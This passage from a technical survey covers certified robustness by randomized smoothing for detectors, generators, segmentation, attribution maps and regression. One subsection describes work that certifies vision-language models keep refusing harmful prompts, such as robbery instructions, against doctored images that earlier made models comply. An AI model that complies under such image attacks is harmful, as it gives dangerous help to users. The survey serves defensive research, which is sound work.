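The bounding-box experiments applied MTCNN, a pretrained face detector, to celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset. They certified input radii from 0.1 to 0.5 with n = 5,000 and m = 10,000, which required about 20,000 runs of the detector per image. With ε = 2σ, the median output radius in Jaccard distance stayed below 0.2 throughout. For a typical photograph, the box under attack is therefore guaranteed to overlap the clean one by at least 80%. Because this is a median, up to half of the photographs may have weaker guarantees. In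 most of the images shown, the smoothed boxes lay almost exactly over the detector's ordinary boxes.

The output radius is 3R, so a radius of 0.2 requires an R of about 0.067. All but about five of the 10,000 noisy boxes must therefore have overlapped the smoothed box by at least 93%. MTCNN's boxes evidently changed very little under this much noise, even without special training. The certificates were weaker at ε = σ, where the noise is twice as large for the same ε.

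BigGAN, an image generator, turns a list of 128 numbers, called latent variables, into a picture of 128 × 128 pixels. The attacker changes these numbers slightly to make the picture look different. Kumar and Goldstein measured the change in LPIPS, with n = 2,000 and m = 10,000. They certified input radii only up to 0.05, which they attributed to the small number of inputs. For comparison, a list of 128 draws from a standard normal distribution, a common input for such generators, has a Euclidean length of about 11. The output radius grew faster with ε than in the other experiments, and they attributed this to the factor of 10. The smoothing error remained low, and the smoothed pictures looked much like the originals.

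The total variation experiments used small networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). One kind, an autoencoder, compressed each image to 256 numbers and rebuilt it. Another rebuilt the image from 256 measurements, which the attacker altered. Kumar and Goldstein trained these networks on noisy data, certified input radii up to 1.0 and used a million samples per certificate. The smoothing error again stayed well below the output radius. Training without noise made both worse, although the certificates remained non-trivial. The results for angular distance followed the same trends.

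They also compared center smoothing with averaging, which has an earlier bound for Euclidean distance. At ε = 2σ that bound is about 0.68 times the square root of the number of pixel values, or 19.04 for MNIST and 37.69 for CIFAR-10. Center smoothing gave smaller radii for every ε tested. The averaging bound is easy to beat, since two MNIST images can be at most √784 = 28 apart. It is loose because it must hold for all inputs at once, whereas center smoothing measures the spread of outputs around one particular input.

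Averaging can still be useful for a network's internal features. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) averages an encoder's feature vectors under Gaussian noise and certifies a lower bound on the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked versions. It also gives the input radius within which the similarity stays at least 0.5. A similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so the two vectors may still differ considerably.

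### When the output radius is too large

Jaccard distance never exceeds 1, so an output radius of 1 or more guarantees nothing. R must therefore be below 1/3 with the factor of 3, or below 0.1 with the factor of 10 for a distance on the same scale. The lower limit requires nearly all the noisy outputs to be very close together already.

Center smoothing gave uninformative bounds when *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) applied it to attribution maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's decision. The distance was 1 minus the cosine similarity, and the maps on MNIST could differ by at most 1. At ε = σ, the certified bounds ranged from 1.207 for an input radius of 0.1 to 1.998 for a radius of 0.5. These bounds all exceed 1, so they hold for any two maps. The paper proposes a rival method, but the numbers are what one would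 expect when outputs spread moderately and the distance requires γ = 2.

A radius below the maximum can still be too large for the task. A guaranteed overlap of 80% may be enough to crop a face for recognition but too little for a robot arm that has to grip an object. The smoothing error doesn't show whether a radius is small enough, since it measures how smoothing changes the output on clean inputs. Kumar and Goldstein did not attack their smoothed models, so it is unclear how much of the output radius an attacker could use and how much comes from the proof's bound being loose.

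A weaker guarantee with a smaller radius is enough for some users. The certification step shows that at any attacked input within the budget, more than half of the noisy outputs lie within R of the clean output. The factor of 3 or 10 is needed only because the smoothed model must return a single output, and its outputs for the clean and attacked inputs may lie on opposite sides of the overlap.

*TrajRS* (2026), which predicts where pedestrians will walk, certifies a statement of this kind. It fixes a safety threshold in advance and tests whether the predicted path stays within that distance of the true one. The result is yes or no, so the ordinary bound for classifiers applies directly. Since the base model outputs several paths, one version of the test requires only the best path to be within the threshold, and another requires all of them to be. Both versions require the true path, so the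 certificate can measure robustness on recorded data but cannot protect a prediction when the true path is not yet known.

### Outputs with several good answers

At a junction, an oncoming car may turn left immediately or wait for the other driver to pass. A good prediction model gives both outcomes some probability. The average of the two paths has the car stopping in the middle of the junction, which neither driver would do.

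Center smoothing avoids the average if one possibility has more than half of the probability, because the smallest ball then fits around that one. The output radius R can still be large. At ε = σ, the ball around the centre has to hold 84% of the noisy outputs, so R must be large enough to reach any alternative with a probability of 20%. The large radius is accurate in the sense that an attacker might be able to change which of the two paths is more likely, but it doesn't measure how stable each path is.

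*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) separates alternative predictions by sorting the noisy predictions into clusters. The method discards outliers within each cluster and averages the rest, then returns one of these averages at random, with probability proportional to its cluster's size. The certificate specifies a small region for each cluster and gives a lower bound on the probability that the prediction lands in one of these regions, for every perturbation within the input radius.

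On driving simulator data, the clustered predictions were on average 27% closer to the true distribution of paths than the results of averaging all predictions after trimming outliers. For a quadrotor drone choosing between routes around obstacles, clustering reduced the collision rate by 90% compared with existing smoothing. Figueiredo and colleagues compared their method with trimmed averaging, so these figures do not show how center smoothing would have performed. An attacker can still change the predicted probability of each alternative. The Gaussian bound allows a perturbation of length 0.5σ to move a path's probability from 60% to anywhere between 40% and 77%.

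### Generated text and images

A distance is hard to choose for generated text, because two sentences can share nearly all their words and have opposite meanings. Treating every distinct sentence as its own class also fails, because the noisy copies of the input may produce hundreds of wordings of the same answer, none of which gets a majority.

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, therefore use a second model to classify the text. They study models that answer a written prompt about an image, and they add noise only to the image. The second model, which they call an oracle, can label each answer harmful or harmless, or match it to one of a robot's commands. It can also group answers that mean the same thing, in which case the smoothed model returns a representative of the largest group. Each method reduces the problem to classification,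 so the usual certified radius applies.

The oracle makes mistakes, and Seferis and colleagues correct for them in the two-class case. If the oracle mistakes each class for the other at rate e, and q is the lower bound on the leading class's probability computed from the oracle's labels, then the true probability is at least (q − e)/(1 − 2e). When q is above one half, this corrected bound is at least q, so they conclude that the uncorrected radius is safe for any error rate below one half.

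This conclusion depends on the errors being symmetric. Suppose 40% of the answers are harmless, and the oracle mislabels 40% of the harmful ones but none of the harmless ones. It then labels 64% of the answers harmless, and the procedure certifies the wrong verdict. It is safer to treat the oracle as part of the base model. The certificate then guarantees that the oracle's majority verdict stays the same, whatever the oracle's error rate, but not that the verdict is correct.

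They tested the method on LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, with σ = 0.5 and Gemma 2, a smaller language model, as the oracle. The prompts asked for harmful content, such as instructions for a robbery, and came from earlier work in which doctored images made models comply. A useful certificate guarantees that the model keeps refusing. For some prompts there was no refusal to certify, because the model mostly gave harmful answers under noise alone.

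Running a large model many times takes a lot of computation, so Seferis and colleagues measured how much the certified radius shrinks with fewer samples. With 100 samples, the average radius was about 60% of the radius with 1,000 samples and about half of the radius with 10,000. These ratios are close to what the confidence limits produce when every noisy copy gets the same verdict, which suggests that the verdicts were nearly unanimous for most certified prompts. On four A100 graphics cards, 100 samples took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for an ordinary answer.

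This certificate does not cover an attacker who can edit the prompt as well as the image. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive a joint bound for changes to the words of a text and the pixels of an image. They apply it to safety filters that judge text and image together, where a harmless caption and a harmless picture may be harmful in combination. Their certificate covers the filter's decision but not the content that a model then generates.

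For image generators, *Cert-LAS* (2026) adds noise to the model's parameters instead of its input. It is designed to let the owner of a text-to-image model use a hidden watermark to prove that a copy is theirs. The certificate guarantees that the watermark survives any change to the parameters up to a stated size, but it does not limit how much the generated images can change.

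## Certifying each part of a segmentation

Center smoothing could in principle limit how many of a segmentation's pixel labels an attack changes, but it would not identify which ones. Certifying each pixel as a separate classification identifies them. A street photograph of 1024 × 2048 pixels requires about 2.1 million classifications, all made from the same noisy copies of the image.

### Two direct approaches that fail

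Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, begin with two direct ways to apply the classifier's certificate. One treats each complete segmentation as a single class and certifies the most common one. If each pixel departs from its usual label in only one of 100,000 noisy copies, each copy still has about 21 pixels with unusual labels, mostly different ones each time. Hardly any two copies produce the same segmentation, so no segmentation gets a majority.

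The other approach certifies every pixel separately and takes the smallest radius as the radius for the image, so one unstable pixel is enough to ruin the certificate for the whole image. Also, if each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, up to 2,100 of the 2.1 million could be wrong on average, and nobody can claim with 99.9% confidence that they all hold.

Fischer and colleagues simulated both approaches on 100 parts, one of which had five times the error rate of the others. The first approach failed at almost any error rate. The second failed once the samples could no longer show that the bad part's label had a majority.

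### One threshold for every pixel

Their own method, SegCertify, fixes a threshold τ between 0.5 and 1 in advance. A pixel gets its most common label if that label's probability under the noise is above τ. Otherwise the model abstains on that pixel. All the certified pixels have passed the same threshold, so they share the radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(τ),

which is 0.67σ for τ = 0.75 and 1.64σ for τ = 0.95. A very stable pixel could have had a larger radius on its own, and the method gives that up. In exchange, an unstable pixel loses only its own label.

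Fischer and colleagues state that the thresholded model's output at the certified pixels does not change under any attack within R. The Gaussian bound guarantees slightly less. If a label's probability is just above τ on the clean image, an attack of length R may reduce it to just above one half. No other label can then win, but the probability is below τ, so the model abstains. An attacker may therefore be able to erase a certified label, though not replace it. For τ = 0.75, the bound rules out erasure by any attack within R only where the label's probability on the clean image is above about 91%. Whether erasure matters depends on how the rest of the system handles pixels without a label. It would be dangerous in a car that treats them as free road.

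### Correcting for two million tests

Like the certificate for classifiers, SegCertify guesses each pixel's top label from one batch of noisy copies and counts how often that label appears in another. It then computes each pixel's p-value, the probability of a count at least this high if the label's true probability were τ. A small p-value is evidence that the true probability is above τ.

With N pixels and an overall error probability α, the Bonferroni correction certifies only the pixels whose p-value is at most α/N. The chance that at least one certificate is wrong is then at most N × α/N = α. This bound holds however strongly the pixels depend on each other, which matters because neighbouring pixels tend to change together.

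For an image of 1024 × 2048 pixels and α = 0.001, the limit α/N is about 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. A pixel that gets the same label in all n copies has a p-value of τⁿ. With τ = 0.75, this falls below the limit at n = 75. A single pixel tested alone would need 25 copies, so the correction for two million tests only triples the number. Doubling the number of pixels adds two or three more copies. Raising the threshold to τ = 0.95 increases the number much more, to 419 copies even for a pixel whose label never changes.

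Pixels whose labels occasionally change under noise need more noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies and τ = 0.75, at least 98 must agree on a pixel's label to certify it. A pixel whose label has a true probability of 95% is well above the threshold, but it gets 98 or more matching labels only about 12% of the time. Many abstentions may therefore be due to the small sample rather than the model.

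The Holm correction recovers some of these pixels without lowering the confidence level. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1), and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. If 90% of the pixels in the example have at least 98 agreeing copies, the threshold for the next pixel is ten times higher, and 97 copies are enough. In Fischer and colleagues' experiments, the correction usually changed the abstention rate by 0.3 percentage points or less, and by 1.7 points at most, because most pixels were far from the threshold. It takes only about 0.1 seconds per image, so there is little reason not to use it. Users who can tolerate a few wrong certificates may instead control the probability of getting more than a chosen number of them. In simulations with a million parts, allowing one error greatly increased the number of parts certified.

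### Results on photographs and 3D shapes

The main tests used 100 images from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with 19 scored classes. Fischer and colleagues trained the base model, a large segmentation network called HRNetV2, on images with noise of σ = 0.25. They ran it on full-size images and on shrunken ones, whose output they scaled back up before certifying. The table gives results with α = 0.001, computed on one GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics card.

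| Image scale | σ | τ | Noisy copies | Radius | Certified and correct pixels | Abstentions | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.17 | 88% | 11% | 93 s |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.34 | 34% | 40% | 92 s |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.17 | 88% | 6% | 76 s |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.34 | 86% | 10% | 76 s |
| 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 500 | 0.41 | 83% | 11% | 229 s |
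| 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 500 | 0.82 | 77% | 20% | 230 s |

At σ = 0.5, shrinking the image to half size raised accuracy from 34% to 86%. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, which cancels part of the noise before it reaches the network. Computing p-values took about 30 seconds of each run with 100 copies, using code that Fischer and colleagues had not optimised for speed.

An ordinary network trained without noise labelled 97% of pixels correctly at full size in half a second. The fall to 88% is modest partly because pixel accuracy mostly reflects large areas such as road and buildings. Mean intersection over union, which compares the predicted and true areas for each class and then averages across classes, gives more weight to small classes. It fell from 0.81 to 0.59.

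Pascal Context, which is more varied and has 59 classes, was harder. The best certified accuracy was 55%, with 22% abstentions, compared with 77% for an ordinary network at the same scale. Fischer and colleagues also certified point clouds from ShapeNet, where the task is to assign each of 2,048 points on an object to a part. With 1,000 noisy copies and τ = 0.75, their best model at σ = 0.25 labelled 78% of points correctly and abstained on 16%. At τ = 0.99, which took 10,000 copies, it labelled 39% correctly. Noise does more damage to point clouds because it moves the points, and a point that moves onto a different part has a different correct label.

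The certified radii are small for images of this size. A Cityscapes photograph has about 6.3 million colour values, so an attack of length 0.17 spread equally over all of them changes each by less than a fiftieth of a grey level. If the attack is confined to a patch of 10 × 10 pixels, it can change each value there by about 2.5 grey levels, or by 12 at the largest radius in the table. The certificates do not cover larger changes, such as a sticker on a road sign.

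### One perturbation has to attack every pixel

SegCertify counts a pixel's label as lost if some attack within the budget might change it. But the attacker must choose a single perturbation for the whole image, and the one most likely to change a label in the top left corner may have little effect on a label in the bottom right. In *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022) use this to prove a collective certificate, which is a lower bound on the number of labels that stay unchanged under any one perturbation within the budget.

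Certificates that consist only of a radius cannot provide such a gain. If every pixel's certificate is a ball around the clean image, a perturbation of length ε in any direction falls outside every ball of radius less than ε, so the collective count equals the ordinary one. A gain requires certificates that depend on where in the image the perturbation falls.

An earlier collective certificate, from 2021, relies on the model's architecture. It helps when each output depends only on a small, known region of the input, because attacks outside that region cannot affect the output. But modern segmentation networks usually take in the whole image, even if they rely mainly on nearby pixels. Localized smoothing instead varies the noise by location. It divides the image into a grid and smooths each cell's labels with a separate noise distribution, using little noise in and near the cell and more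 noise far away. The relevant region stays clear, and the heavy noise elsewhere makes the labels robust to distant changes.

The Gaussian bound carries over if we measure each coordinate's perturbation in units of its own noise. A label with probability p survives a perturbation δ whenever

Σ δ_d²/σ_d² < (Φ⁻¹(p))²,

where δ_d is the change to coordinate d and σ_d is the noise there. Suppose an image has two halves, and the model smooths each half's labels with σ = 0.25 in that half and σ = 1 in the other. Every label has probability 95%, so the right-hand side is about 2.71. To break the certificates in one half, the attacker needs a perturbation of length 0.41, all of it in that half. To break both at once, the attacker has to split the perturbation evenly and needs a total length of 0.56. Against an attacker with a budget of 0.5, the pixel-by-pixel count guarantees no labels at all, while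 the collective certificate guarantees half of them.

For a real image, a solver looks for the division of the budget that breaks the most certificates. The exact problem is a mixed-integer linear program, which is slow to solve when large. Schuchardt and colleagues shrink it by grouping pixels that have the same noise and similar certificates. They also solve a relaxed version, which gives a lower bound on the number of surviving labels.

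This method doesn't necessarily beat ordinary smoothing, because a model with equal noise everywhere may start with better individual certificates. However, Schuchardt and colleagues report both higher accuracy and stronger certificates than existing methods on image segmentation and on labelling the nodes of a graph. The method takes more computation, because every grid cell needs its own noisy copies. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) cites 153,600 runs of the network and 1,204 seconds per Cityscapes image, about 15 times as many runs as for SegCertify in the same comparison.

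### A coarser label instead of none

Suppose the model labels a pixel "car" in 50% of the noisy copies, "truck" in 45% and "road" in 5%. No label reaches τ = 0.75, so SegCertify abstains, even though the model labels the pixel as some kind of vehicle in 95% of the copies. The same bound also applies to the yes/no event "the label is car or truck".

In *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024), Anani and co-authors give uncertain pixels a coarser label from a hierarchy of classes. The method must choose the level using different samples from those used in the test, as it does when guessing the top label. Otherwise it could try several levels and keep whichever happened to pass, which would make the statistics invalid.

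In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) list Cityscapes results for both methods. With τ = 0.75, coarser labels reduced abstentions from 7% to 5% of pixels at σ = 0.25, and from 26% to 15% at σ = 0.5. With τ = 0.95 and σ = 0.5, abstentions fell from 39% to 28%. Coarse and fine labels count equally in these percentages. A braking system may need only the label "vehicle", but a label that merges pedestrians with lamp posts would be of little use to it.

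### Networks with a built-in limit

None of these smoothing methods is fast enough for a car that must interpret each frame in a fraction of a second. Massena and colleagues avoid sampling by constraining the network. Their network has a known Lipschitz constant L, so changing the input by a length ε changes the output by at most Lε. They construct each layer so that multiplying the layers' constants gives a useful value of L.

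The network gives each pixel a score for every class and picks the highest. If the top two scores differ by M, the smallest change that closes this gap lowers the higher score by M/2 and raises the other by M/2, and has length M/√2. The pixel's certified radius is therefore M/(√2 L). The guarantee is deterministic, needs one run of the network, and applies to the network itself, without added noise.

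It also yields a collective certificate with little extra computation. The limit Lε applies to the scores of all pixels together, so the squared radii of the pixels an attacker changes can add up to at most ε². If a million pixels each have a radius of 0.001, an attacker with ε = 0.1 can change at most 0.1²/0.001² = 10,000 of them, or 1%. Finding the bound for unequal radii only requires sorting the pixels by radius and adding up the smallest squared radii until the next one would push the sum above ε².

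Massena and colleagues compared their network with SegCertify on Cityscapes images of 1024 × 1024 pixels, counting abstentions as errors.

| Attack length | Method | Runs of the network | Time per image | Certified pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz network | 1 | 0.1 s | 81.8% |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 60 | 60 s | 53.5% |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 80 | 62 s | 83.1% |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz network | 1 | 0.1 s | 77.3% |
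| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 60 s | 38.9% |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 63 s | 84.8% |

The correction for multiple tests causes the poor results with 60 copies. With a million pixels, even a pixel that gets the same label in all 60 copies can be certified only for τ up to about 0.71, so a radius of 0.17 requires σ ≥ 0.31, and the network has to label very noisy images. With 120 copies, σ = 0.2 is enough, and smoothing is clearly more accurate than the Lipschitz network at this radius.

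The constraint lowers accuracy somewhat even without an attack. When Massena and colleagues trained for accuracy alone, the constrained network labelled 92.1% of pixels correctly, compared with 94.4% for the same architecture without constraints. That network was still not robust enough to certify, so they gave up more accuracy for robustness. Training was 2.4 times slower with small batches and 1.1 times slower with large ones. The method also excludes standard attention layers, which have no Lipschitz constant, so unlike smoothing it cannot certify an existing model.

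Overall accuracy is again a poor guide to how well small objects are protected. For the class "person" in Cityscapes, the guaranteed intersection over union was 47% without an attack, 32% at an attack length of 0.01, and only 4% at 0.1. At 0.1, the same kind of certificate guaranteed that 82% of all pixels stayed correct. People occupy few pixels, so an attacker can direct the whole attack at them. For polyp detection in endoscopy images, the certificate at length 0.1 could not rule out an attack that hid up to 61% of the polyp pixels. Both guarantees are too weak for safety-critical use, although they are worst-case bounds and actual attacks may do much less damage.

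### Bounds for random perturbations

Hashemi and colleagues use conformal inference, a statistical method that uses a sample of past errors to calculate a range for the next one. They draw random perturbations within a chosen radius, run the base model on each perturbed image, and record the largest scaled deviation of any score from its average for that image. They use a high-ranking value among these deviations to set intervals for all the scores simultaneously. The method certifies a pixel if the lower end of its top class's interval is above the upper end of every other class's interval.

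On Cityscapes, with 921 perturbed images, the intervals held for at least 99% of random perturbations, with 99.7% confidence. A single number covers the whole image, so the method needs no correction for millions of tests. The method took 210 seconds per image and left less than 0.08% of pixels uncertified at every radius from 0.17 to 0.82. SegCertify's abstentions went from 7% to 39% over the same range. For other datasets, Hashemi and colleagues needed a more elaborate version, which approximates each output by a mixture of sampled outputs and then bounds the remaining error. This version took 6 to 18 minutes per image.

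The two sets of percentages measure different things. SegCertify's guarantee covers every perturbation within the radius, whereas the conformal guarantee covers perturbations drawn from an assumed uniform distribution. In an image with 6.3 million values, a random perturbation of length 0.82 is nearly perpendicular to any direction an attacker would choose, and its component along that direction is typically about 0.0003. This probably explains why the uncertified share hardly grew with the radius. An attacker can also search for the 1% of perturbations that the conformal guarantee leaves out.

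Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees differ and leave an extension to worst-case distributions for future work. Their method certifies the ordinary model, with no noise added in use. It suits sensor noise and other disturbances that nobody has chosen, provided that the assumed distribution is realistic, but it should not count as a defence against an adversary.

### Certifying an explanation pixel by pixel

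An attribution map scores each pixel's influence on a classifier's decision. Small perturbations can completely change the map without changing the decision. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) turns the map into a two-class segmentation, in which the highest-scoring K% of pixels are "important" and the rest "unimportant". SegCertify then certifies each pixel's class or abstains. Certifying pixels separately avoids a weakness of bounds on the distance between whole maps, which a few unstable pixels can make useless.

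They tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images and 100 noisy copies of each. Setting σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75 gives a certified radius of 0.10. For maps computed at the input pixels, the most robust method was RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the classifier's output changes. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the output back through the network, came second. The other methods that work backwards through the network, including plain gradients, had almost no certified pixels.

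A stable map may still be meaningless. At the final layer of one network, plain gradients had very high certification rates because they produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image. Anani and colleagues therefore also arranged four images of different classes in a grid and checked whether the certified important pixels fell in the correct image. With K = 10%, nearly all of them did for RISE and LRP. When the researchers deleted the certified pixels, the classifier's confidence also dropped fastest for these two methods.

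Choosing a small K is also an easy way to inflate the share of certified pixels. If a map ranked pixels at random and K were 5%, each pixel would be unimportant in 95% of the noisy copies, well above the 75% threshold. With 100 copies, SegCertify would certify roughly 44% of the pixels as unimportant, and with enough copies nearly all of them. The number of pixels certified as important is harder to inflate this way, because a random map would almost never produce any.

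## Certifying numerical outputs by percentiles

In segmentation, a vote among noisy copies of an input can determine each pixel's label because the model chooses from a fixed list. Numerical outputs, such as the edge of a bounding box or a pedestrian's future position, rarely match exactly across noisy copies, so voting is unsuitable. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed returning the median or another percentile of the noisy outputs in *Detection as Regression*, and proved limits on how far an attack can change it.

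### Why averages give weak bounds

The obvious way to smooth a number is to average it over the noisy copies. Researchers still do this: *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) defines its smoothed model as an average. If the output always lies between l and u, we can rescale it to run from 0 to 1 and apply the Gaussian bound for scores. An average of g on the clean input then stays, under any attack of length ε, between the two values of

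l + (u − l) Φ(Φ⁻¹((g − l)/(u − l)) ± ε/σ).

Suppose a detector places the left edge of a box in an image 1,000 pixels wide, and the average position is 500. For ε = σ, the formula guarantees only that the average stays between 159 and 841 under attack. The interval is this wide even if the detector puts the edge between 499 and 501 in every noisy copy, because the formula uses only the average and the range of possible positions. The width also depends on where the edge is. For an average of 50, the interval runs from 4 to 259, so the guarantees are weakest for edges near the middle of the image.

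If the output is unbounded, averaging gives no guarantee, because a rare output can be so large that a slight increase in its probability moves the average arbitrarily far.

### From a yes/no event to an interval

Percentiles avoid both problems. For any number y, "the output is at most y" is a yes/no event. If it has probability F(y) on the clean input, its probability on the attacked input is at least

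Φ(Φ⁻¹(F(y)) − ε/σ).

The p-th percentile is the smallest y for which the event's probability reaches p, with p written as a fraction. To find an upper limit on the attacked percentile, we need a y for which the expression above is at least p. Rearranging gives F(y) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ), so the clean percentile of that order is the upper limit. The mirror-image argument gives the lower limit. Under any attack of length ε, the p-th percentile therefore stays between the clean percentiles of order

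Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ).

For the median, these are about the 31st and 69th percentiles at ε = 0.5σ, the 16th and 84th at ε = σ, and the 2nd and 98th at ε = 2σ. In the example, the detector's outputs all lay between 499 and 501, so the median stays in that range.

The bound is exact for some models. If the base model returns one coordinate of its input, the noisy outputs have standard deviation σ and their 84th percentile is σ above the median. An attack of length σ on that coordinate moves the median by exactly σ.

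A percentile other than the median suits a user who is more concerned about errors in one direction. For example, a system that estimates stopping distances might return the 90th percentile. At ε = σ, this value stays between the 61st and about the 99th percentiles. The upper limit is then so far into the tail that a few extreme outputs can make it very large.

In practice, the percentiles come from a sample, so the procedure has to widen the interval slightly. It sorts the n noisy outputs and uses the binomial distribution to find a position in the list that lies beyond the true percentile with high probability. Chiang and colleagues used 2,000 samples with σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, for which the true percentiles are the 7.5th and 92.5th. To be 99.999% sure of each limit, the procedure has to use roughly the 5th and 95th percentiles of the sample. The confidence level is strict because an image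 can have many limits. An image with 20 boxes has 100 numbers and 200 limits, and the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 0.2%.

### Turning boxes into a fixed list

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with four coordinates, a class label, and a score for how likely it is to contain an object. The list has no fixed length or order. A median of "the left edge of the third box" is meaningful only if the third box marks the same object in every noisy copy.

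Chiang and colleagues treat the whole detector as a black box, including the step that removes duplicate boxes. Their procedure makes noisy copies of the image, passes each through a denoising network, and runs the detector. It then divides the boxes into bins by class label and by which cell of a 3 × 3 grid contains the box's centre. Within each bin, it sorts the boxes by position and pads the end of shorter lists with infinity. It then computes a median and interval for each number in the resulting list. An infinite upper limit means that an attack might make the box disappear.

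A missed object can loosen the certified limits for other objects. Suppose three cars have left edges at 100, 400 and 700, and the detector misses the first one in 10% of the noisy copies. In those copies, the list reads 400, 700, infinity. Since the interval extends to the 95th percentile of the sample, the upper limit is now 400 for the first car, 700 for the second and infinity for the third, which means the third might disappear. This happens even if the detector locates the second and third cars perfectly in every copy. Binning reduces the problem, because a missed dog no longer shifts the list of cars. But a box near the border between two grid cells may switch bins from one noisy copy to the next.

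The fifth number for each box is its label, which the method certifies only if the label's lower and upper limits are equal. Without binning by label, the median label may be a poor choice. If car, bus and truck are classes 1, 2 and 3, and the detector predicts them on 40%, 20% and 40% of the noisy copies, the median label is "bus", the least frequent of the three.

Taking the median of each coordinate separately has a similar weakness. Chiang and colleagues count it as an advantage that percentile smoothing always returns an output the base model can produce, but this is true only for a single number, not for a whole box. If three equally common boxes extend horizontally from 10 to 60, 20 to 30 and 40 to 50, the medians give a box from 20 to 50, which the detector never produced.

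### Worst-case overlap and certified detections

Detectors are usually evaluated by intersection over union, which measures how well a box fits an object. To find its lowest value under attack, Chiang and colleagues build 16 boxes from the upper and lower limits of the four coordinates and take the smallest intersection over union among them. If the intervals are so wide that opposite edges could meet, they set it to zero.

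If the true box is 100 × 100 pixels and each predicted coordinate is certified to within 5 pixels of the correct value, the worst case is a predicted box of 90 × 90 pixels, which has an overlap of 81%. With limits of 15 pixels, the worst case is a 70 × 70 box with an overlap of 49%, just below the 50% needed to count as a correct detection. This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes an attacker can push all four edges to their limits at once, which may not be possible with a single perturbation.

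The experiments used YOLOv3, a widely used detector, on 5,000 images of everyday scenes from MS-COCO. Average precision (AP) summarises how many of the predicted boxes are correct and how many of the real objects the detector finds. Certified AP is a lower bound on AP under any attack of length up to 0.36. All the smoothed versions in the table sort boxes by location.

| Version | AP without attack | Certified AP |
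|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 48.7% | none |
| Smoothed, no bins | 21.5% | 1.2% |
| Smoothed, bins by location | 28.9% | 2.7% |
| Smoothed, bins by label | 29.8% | 3.3% |
| Smoothed, bins by both | 32.0% | 4.2% |
| Smoothed, bins by both, no denoiser | 9.5% | 0.4% |

Even the best version of smoothing lowers the detector's AP by a third, and the guarantee is very weak. Two other detectors, Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN, had higher AP than YOLOv3 before smoothing, but their certified APs were only 1.7% and 1.5%. Chiang and colleagues concede that these results are far below what real applications require.

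A separate test on 500 images kept only boxes with high scores. Without an attack, the smoothed detector found 16.1% of the objects, and 89.3% of its boxes were correct. At ε = 0.36, the certificate guaranteed that it would still find 9.1% of the objects, more than half of those it found without an attack. But only 28.9% of its boxes were guaranteed to be correct, mainly because the certificate could not rule out extra boxes. These figures imply that the smoothed detector might output about 1.75 times as many boxes under attack as on clean images. At ε = 0.5, the factor rises to 2.4.

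Chiang and colleagues also attacked the smoothed detector, and the number of objects it found fell by only 1.1%. They conclude that the bound is probably loose. But the attack was fairly weak, with 20 steps and only five noisy samples to estimate each gradient, so a stronger one might cause a considerably larger drop.

### Intervals compared with distances

Percentiles usually give a tighter guarantee than center smoothing when the outputs are single numbers, or lists whose entries match across noisy copies. Suppose the noisy outputs for one number follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. At ε = σ, the median can move by at most s. Center smoothing uses a ball that holds 84% of the outputs, which has a radius of about 1.4s, and triples that radius to get an output radius of about 4.2s, ignoring sampling error.

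A distance is the better choice when the parts of one output can't be reliably matched to the parts of another. If a detector's boxes often appear, vanish or swap places, center smoothing can use Jaccard distance to compare the combined regions they cover, without matching individual boxes. This problem hardly arose in the face-box experiment, because its photographs were portraits.

Distances also suit images, because the user cares about perceptual similarity and separate intervals for thousands of pixels would allow combinations that no model would generate. Center smoothing returns a complete output of the base model, so its result cannot be a mixture of several boxes.

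### Trimmed averages for regression

When the noisy outputs are normally distributed, the median of a large sample has about 1.57 times the variance of the average. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, 2024) studies a compromise that removes a fraction α of the sorted outputs from each end and averages the rest. With α = 0 this is the ordinary average, and as α approaches one half it becomes the median.

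The certificate starts from a region that the user considers acceptable. A system that works out a camera's position in a scene 100 metres across might accept errors of up to 0.5 metres. Suppose 99% of the outputs for noisy copies of the clean input fall within this region. By the Gaussian bound, an attack slightly longer than σ leaves at least 90% inside. A trimmed average discards the αn lowest and αn highest of n outputs, so it is certain to be inside if no more than αn of them are outside, even if these all lie on the same side. The binomial distribution gives a lower bound on the probability of this.

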